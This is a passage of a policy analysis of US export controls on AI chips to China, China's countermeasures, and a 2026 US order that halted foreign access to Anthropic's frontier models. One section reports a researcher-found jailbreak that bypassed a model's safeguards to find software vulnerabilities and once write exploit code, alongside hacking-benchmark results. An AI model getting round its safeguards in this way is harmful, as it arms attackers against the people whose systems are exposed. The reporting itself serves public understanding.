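Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two reasons for the reversal. He said it was part of a deal to get Chinese rare-earth magnets, and that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while keeping its best chips back. A water scholar would recognise the second reason as integration.

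In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to send certain chips to China with case-by-case review.

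The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) put American buyers first. An exporter has to certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not divert factory capacity from American users of similar or better chips. The Chinese buyer has to show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chip. China would therefore get what was left after American demand, much as a downstream state might receive only the water its upstream neighbour did not need.

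### The November 2026 rule

These measures did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

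The interim final rule of November 2026 is an attempt to end this business. Accounts date it differently because it was issued in several steps. The press release from BIS (2026) is dated 15 November, and the Commerce Department filed the text for public inspection on the 16th. Morrison Foerster confirm that the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. The "interim final" form let the department skip much of the usual rulemaking process, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The department is taking comments after the rule took effect, until 19 January.

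The main provision in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Officials will review applications case by case. They will exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that shopping sites and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

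Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than developers now use to train a leading model. An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres networked to work as one.

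The rule also requires a licence when a data centre that bought its chips for permitted users later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Sellers normally lose control of a chip once it is delivered, which was one of the clearest differences between compute and a river. The November rule reduces that difference, because the United States now claims a say over who uses a chip for as long as it is in service. This claim may be hard to enforce, because an operator can keep its chips running despite the rule. The main penalty is that the operator may not be able to buy more.

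A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. BIS presumably trusts American companies more, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local firms in five growing markets.

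BIS also warns other governments that it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. It can also add countries to the list of five.

The third provision requires chip manufacturers and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a restricted country. According to TechSpot, this makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC.

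### A divided hegemon

Theories of hegemony tend to treat the hegemon as a single actor, and this rule is a good example of why that can mislead. BIS's own press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, called that unprecedented and told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Treasury and other agencies had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports and that Commerce had stood in the way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying the president in the other direction, for looser controls and more direct sales to China. The rule came out days after Huang had resigned over reports about personal conduct, including a relationship with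 a former Megaspeed executive. (Nvidia has since reinstated Huang.)

Some parts of the US government wanted capture, others containment or integration, and policy on the H20 and H200 changed as they won or lost, so the reversals were probably not steps in a plan.

| Measure | What it did | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 controls | Withheld the fastest chips and advanced chip-making tools from China | Capture |
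| Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023 | Closed off other suppliers of tools | Containment |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Offered allies free access and most other countries a capped share | Integration for allies, containment for the middle tier |
| H20 sales, 2025, and H200 licences, 2026 | Let China buy weaker or older chips on American terms | Integration, with a good deal of containment |
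| November 2026 rule | Restricted renting by Chinese companies, and sales to five more countries | Capture toward China, containment toward the five |

"Capture" is a slightly awkward label for the first controls, because the United States did not take chips from China. But like a state that builds a dam, it acted alone to keep a resource that would otherwise have flowed to a neighbour, and it asked for nothing that China could have given in return. The H20 and H200 sales are the only measures in the table that offered China a benefit, and the United States could end them at any time.

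### First effects in Southeast Asia

The rule had effects before anyone had applied for a licence under it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Banks have reportedly paused loans, and data-centre operators that rent to Chinese companies are said to be looking for buyers for their Nvidia hardware.

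The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, expected the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing at existing and planned data centres in the region. Malaysia's government was already considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips. It may want the law for its own reasons, but the law would also help persuade BIS that Malaysia does not tolerate evasion.

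The rule also requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with authority over the centre of a network can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Even if BIS granted every licence, it would learn who is using the chips. A river hegemon gets little information this way, because the water itself doesn't identify its users.

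Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies that must comply, calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable, so lawsuits seem likely.

### Chinese chips, and the refusal of American ones

Huawei leads the effort to replace Nvidia in China. It released its first large AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, in 2019, and in 2025 it was selling a version called the 910C. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found that the 910C ran models at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but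 used almost four times as much electricity. The extra electricity use is a reasonable trade for China, which can build power stations more easily than advanced chip factories.

China is limited more by how many AI chips it can make than by how fast they are. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to make advanced circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 McGuire estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, with Huawei's output growing but Nvidia's growing faster. Both had reason to stress China's weakness, since Kessler was defending the controls and McGuire argues for keeping them, and forecasts in this field quickly go out of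 date.

In 2025, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that some 910Cs contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A country that replaces foreign chips with ones containing foreign parts still depends on the same chokepoints, although stockpiles can hide this for a few years. The factory provision in the November rule targets this kind of supply.

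China's government has also discouraged companies from buying American chips even when the US allowed the sales. Within weeks of the H20's return in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs officers not to let the H200 in. About two weeks later, it reported that the authorities had approved a first batch.

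Ethiopia did much the same when it turned down Egypt's money for the Renaissance Dam. In both cases the weaker party gave up a benefit because accepting it would have left the stronger one with some influence. But in China the burden falls on companies that would often prefer to buy from Nvidia. A ban on purchases gives Huawei customers it might not win on quality, and their orders pay for its next chip.

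### Renting, smuggling and giving models away

Renting chips abroad was China's cheapest answer, and a good example of what water scholars call resistance. A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia got more compute under the existing order without changing who controlled the chips. The November rule showed the weakness of this approach, since the United States could restrict the rentals with one document.

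Smuggling has the same limitation, but a smuggled chip is hard to take back from the buyer. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An Nvidia server uses about 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so this would be very roughly a million chips. If that is right, China has obtained several times as many restricted chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

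The total rests partly on private data, but Nanos and colleagues also show a method that anyone can check. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

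That ratio alone does not measure smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that China may legally buy. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at the price per machine. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one full of AI chips. On this basis, they estimate that the trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be about 27,000 machines, or about 220,000 accelerators if each held eight. They believe that even more chips reach China through re-exports from the United States.

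The prices are fairly convincing evidence that restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. The quantity is much less certain, because a few very expensive machines can raise an average and SemiAnalysis sells the private data behind its larger figure.

Chinese developers have also answered by publishing their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A developer short of chips can then reach foreign users without running the models for them, because the users supply the compute, often on Nvidia chips that the developer itself could not buy. Open-weight models also weaken one part of American ideational power, the idea that advanced AI is something one rents from an American company.

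It is hard to say how much of this is a response to the controls. A company that is behind may publish its models to attract attention regardless of export rules, as Meta did in the United States. Training the models also still takes many chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

### Rare earths as issue linkage

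China is weak in advanced chips but very strong in refining minerals, so it has used minerals to bargain over chips. Uzbekistan used the same tactic, known as issue linkage, when it used its gas and railways against upstream neighbours. China first required licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, soon after the United States sharply raised tariffs. Factories in several countries ran short of rare-earth magnets, and by July the United States had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

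The next round began on 30 September 2025, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule. It would have extended American restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned affiliates, and so to thousands of Chinese firms. Nine days later China announced its broadest rare-earth controls so far. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), they added five elements and for the first time covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They also provided for case-by-case review when the materials were for making advanced chips. In covering foreign-made products, China copied the foreign direct product rule, which the United States has long applied to semiconductors.

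Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same year and lowered some tariffs. The deal did not ease US restrictions on advanced chips. In November 2026 both sides extended the truce by only two months.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status in early December 2026 |
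|---|---|---|
| October 2025 rare-earth, battery and superhard-material controls | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Export ban on 16 American entities | China | Suspended until early January 2027 |
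| April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | China | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | China | In force |
| Limits on advanced chips, including the November rule | United States | In force |

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the Chinese date, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives the matching American one. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) adds that exporters must still apply to the ministry before selling dual-use items to those entities. The truce leaves some Chinese licensing requirements in force. Global Rift notes that these cover dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China can therefore slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

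China's leverage did not prevent the November rule. On 17 November, the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They spoke warmly but reached no settlement on AI chips or export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

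On 24 November China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban anyway. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". It could also mean that China's threats are weaker than they sound, or that its government prefers to keep the threat for talks on a longer trade deal. The shorter extensions give some support to the last explanation. A one-year suspension had left China with little to bargain over while it lasted, whereas the new ones expire within weeks of each other and just before the 90-day deadline for data centres. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits with Xi in 2026.

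China has therefore used rare earths to win tariff relief, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and, apparently, access to the H20, but not to the best chips. Its leverage may also have delayed the November rule by several months, since Commerce was holding back while the truce was in place, but Nvidia's lobbying could equally explain the delay. Using rare earths this way also has a drawback for China, because it gives its own customers a reason to build an alternative. In July 2025 the US defence department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and to guarantee it a minimum price.

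### What the controls have cost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines how export controls affected American companies that had been selling to China. It combines lists of Chinese firms under US controls with data on companies' suppliers and customers, and compares American suppliers that had a customer newly under controls with those that did not.

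The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. They did not replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5% relative to expectations, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their bank lending, profits and employment also declined.

This is good evidence that controls restrict more trade than their text requires, because companies drop Chinese customers rather than work out which ones are safe to sell to. The halted deliveries to Southeast Asia in November look like the same behaviour. But the study covers export controls in general, many of them older than the AI chip limits, and measures American losses, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the controls slowed Chinese AI.

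The amount of compute is a better guide to that. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies have reason to hide clusters that contain smuggled ones. Capacity rented abroad also counts toward the host country, so China probably had access to somewhat more than 15%.

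The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. If compute alone determined how good models are, a fivefold disadvantage would put Chinese models a little over a year behind, given how fast training runs have been growing. Chinese developers therefore seem to do better than expected from their hardware. They may use it more efficiently, learn from published American work and from the outputs of American models, or have more chips than estimated.

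### Held back, or pushed ahead

Supporters of the controls infer from these numbers that the policy is working. Critics, who have included Nvidia, reply that the controls created the Chinese industry they were meant to prevent. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero and that Chinese rivals were taking its place.

Showing that the controls hold China back requires evidence that China has less compute than it would have had without them, and that this affects its models. The first claim is hard to doubt, since companies would hardly pay smugglers or build data centres in Malaysia to get around the controls if Huawei's chips were nearly as good and easy to get. The second claim has weaker support. A seven-month lag in Chinese models is evidence that the controls work only if the lag would have been shorter without them. Chinese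 models were already behind before the controls could have had much effect, because chips bought earlier kept working and Nvidia could sell the H800 until late 2023.

Anyone arguing that the US controls sped up China's chipmaking would have to show that investment or output rose faster after October 2022 than existing plans would have produced. New Chinese factories are not enough evidence, because China's programme to make its own chips is much older than the controls. China set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, set targets for self-sufficiency. Huawei's first Ascend 910 came out in 2019.

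American pressure began before 2022, which complicates even that comparison. The United States nearly put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business with an export ban in 2018, and it restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. These measures could explain some of the "existing" trend, but the 2014 fund and the 2015 plan came before them.

The controls most plausibly changed who buys Chinese chips. Before 2022 the state could subsidise a chip designer, but it could not easily make Alibaba or ByteDance choose an inferior product when Nvidia would sell them a better one. The controls cut off the better product and made Chinese AI companies worry about future supply. This gave domestic designers large customers with difficult problems to solve, which subsidies alone rarely provide. The controls also made it politically easier for the Chinese government to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 when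 sales resumed.

The two views can both be right, because the controls can leave China with less compute for several years and a stronger chip industry afterward. Which effect matters more depends on how much advantage a few years' lead in AI brings and on whether Chinese factories can overcome their lack of EUV machines. If McGuire's forecast is right, the controls on chip-making tools have done more to preserve the American lead than the controls on chips, because they limit China's ability to make its own chips.

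The H20 is the closest thing to a test of whether better terms would have slowed China's search for a substitute. In July 2025 the United States offered access to the chip again, and China's government told companies to be wary of it. By then the United States had granted and withdrawn access to the same chip within a few months, so even a generous offer could not have been very reassuring. China might have responded differently to an offer in 2021, but its government was paying for an alternative even then, when Chinese companies could buy whatever Nvidia made.

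## The June 2026 order that cut foreign access to Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours the company switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Unlike export controls on chips, the order took full effect the same evening. It made no exception for allies such as Britain and France.

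| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House issues an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for both, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
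| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users around the world |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and released it for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems against hackers.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, though its older models kept working.

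Businesses that used the new models in their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

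### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

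BIS can impose such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China. Commerce had never sent one that covered all foreigners.

The weakest part of the legal argument is the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. A user sends a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. BIS published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

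Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still finds the government's authority plausible. The law defines controlled "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so a model's answer might qualify if it helps a hacker build a cyberweapon. But that would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, and to block every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter those answers out.

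A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department had used, what would persuade it to restore access, and whether models it had not restricted had the same capabilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

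Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities.

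The government and the company disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out of its first statement, but said that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code.

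Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. The government's letter contained no technical detail. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this capability from foreign spies, who could have got the same help elsewhere.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But the government soon restrained Anthropic's main competitor too. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. Personal hostility may have made the order against Anthropic harsher, but it does not explain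 the restrictions on OpenAI.

### Access returns, with conditions

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that allied governments still did not know when they would get access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

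To get the remaining controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, a share of its computing capacity for government research, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

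Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, but the government kept much of its influence over who could use them. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other organisations, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

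The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA did not have. It is hard to tell how much of the delay Washington caused, because Anthropic had chosen to restrict Mythos before the government stepped in.

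### Who held the switch

| Pillar | US government | Anthropic | Allied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical position | Has legal authority over the company | Upstream of its users, but subject to its home country's law | Downstream of both |
| Material power | Can impose criminal and civil penalties | Has the models and the engineers who understand them | Have money and large markets, but little frontier compute |
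| Bargaining power | Decides who needs a licence and who is exempt | Can offer fixes, early access and testing | Can lobby, and raise the matter at summits |
| Ideational power | Can invoke national security | Has a reputation for caution and the support of many security experts | Can argue that a good supplier has to be reliable |

Anthropic normally looks like the hegemon over its customers. In June it had the technical means to turn the models off, but it could not lawfully refuse to do so. The government decided which countries could use the models, and Anthropic carried out that decision. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not companies, will decide which models are too dangerous.

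The company still had some bargaining power. Officials could order a shutdown, but they needed Anthropic's engineers to fix the safeguards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in support of the company. A long ban could also have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, which the government wants to promote. Anthropic got the controls lifted in 18 days, while limits on chips for China have lasted four years.

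Part of the reason may be that the shutdown cut off American companies too. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing voters, and a future order might last much longer. The list of 26 June was a step in that direction, since it restored Mythos 5 to American institutions while most foreign partners waited.

Anthropic's own statements and actions also made the order easier to defend. The company had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held the model back from general release, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Amodei also wanted independent assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, but the company got neither. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the episode as part of the "securitisation" of frontier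 AI. Water scholars describe the same tactic on rivers. Once officials treat access as a matter of national security, they can decide who gets it largely out of public view.

### Asking Washington for guarantees

Allies first responded by asking for exemptions. The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the EU was lobbying as well.

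The G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days later. French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

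A scheme like this would help the countries on the list, but the United States would still decide which countries were on it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to ask for concessions in return for continued access, such as limits on cooperation with Chinese technology firms. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar terms in exchange for American chips and data centres.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate a firmer guarantee, under which the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and provide a remedy when it cuts them off. Only a government could give such a guarantee. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept the models running in June, because the company would still have had to obey the order.

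The supply guarantee in the treaty between South Africa and Lesotho has lasted, but South Africa was both the stronger state and the customer, so it could insist on the promise. America's allies would be asking the stronger side to limit itself in a field it regards as vital to its security. Woodward and Rogoyski write that such assurances "are never fully credible". Their advice still makes sense if the guarantee is one protection among several, since even a weak promise of consultation might give a hospital or power company some time to prepare.

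### What governments have paid for

European politicians also responded by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and data that a country controls itself. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A German member of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Macron promised more money for French AI.

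Woodward and Rogoyski have collected figures on the larger national programmes, which run only to mid-2026. The EU's investment target below comes from Nolan.

| Programme | Plans | Money | Results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Four or five sites with about 100,000 AI processors each | €422 billion target for technology over ten years, with financing unconfirmed | No figure |
| UK | Twenty times more public compute by 2030 | £2 billion committed | Public capacity up from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year |
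| UAE | A five-gigawatt AI campus | About $148 billion reportedly deployed since early 2024, at home and abroad | The Falcon open-weight models |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts of data centres | More than $100 billion planned | No figure |

(An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.)

These programmes are poor evidence of a response to the order because they began before it. The EU published its investment package on 3 June, nine days before anyone lost access. Britain started expanding its public computing capacity in 2025, and the Emirati spending goes back to 2024. Governments were evidently already worried about dependence. The order may have strengthened the case for these programmes, but new data centres take years to build, so promises made in June could not have produced much capacity by December.

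The plans are also less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security, found that about 70% of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The UAE and Japan together accounted for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment. Under the EU's proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble" and said American pressure had weakened it.

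There is even less evidence of a shift to open-weight models. CEPA, a Washington research institute, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries will turn to Chinese models. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives figures for how many customers have moved. In a survey of companies backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of respondents ran most of their work on open-weight models. Those companies may simply have wanted cheaper models, and an industry group cited the survey while lobbying against restrictions on open-weight models.

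### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments often seek the wrong kind of independence. A state can control the training of models or control inference, which means running models that others have trained. They think most states could control inference, but only the United States and China could train frontier models.

The main obstacle to training is its rising cost. Epoch AI found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that could just afford the largest run today would, on the same budget, have only a twelfth of the money it needed two years later. A cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs three to five billion dollars and uses 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public programme, uses about five megawatts.

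However, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model. Running a downloaded model costs even less. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for government and essential services at tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language at less than ten million. These are their own rough estimates, and a government would presumably pay a lot more if it wanted every hospital and school to use the system.

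One candidate for this role is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, which would need only about 100 kilowatts at the power consumption typical of Nvidia servers. However, a single installation could not serve a whole country.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times. In another test, of 41 flaws in web browser software, it never gained full control of the program, whereas the strongest closed models averaged about 20 successes. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary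 customers would not get the same performance.

A fallback of this quality would be useful for much routine security work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to patch first. It would be less useful against an attacker with a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, which is why they propose several layers of protection:

- Governments negotiate for continued access to frontier models.
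- Important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve.
- They store that model's weights locally, with enough hardware to run it, and regularly practise switching over.
- Small states pool computing capacity with their neighbours.
- Governments train people who can test and operate the models, and keep paying for basic cybersecurity.

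The third layer is probably the most valuable, since it would have kept some service running on the evening of 12 June. The US government has adopted a similar policy for itself. A week before the order, the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

The June order lasted less than three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The later limits on GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 support them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and American limits on encryption software did collapse by 2000. But controls that eventually fail can still do a lot of harm to a country that spends a year or two without the best models.

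### Resistance or counter-hegemony

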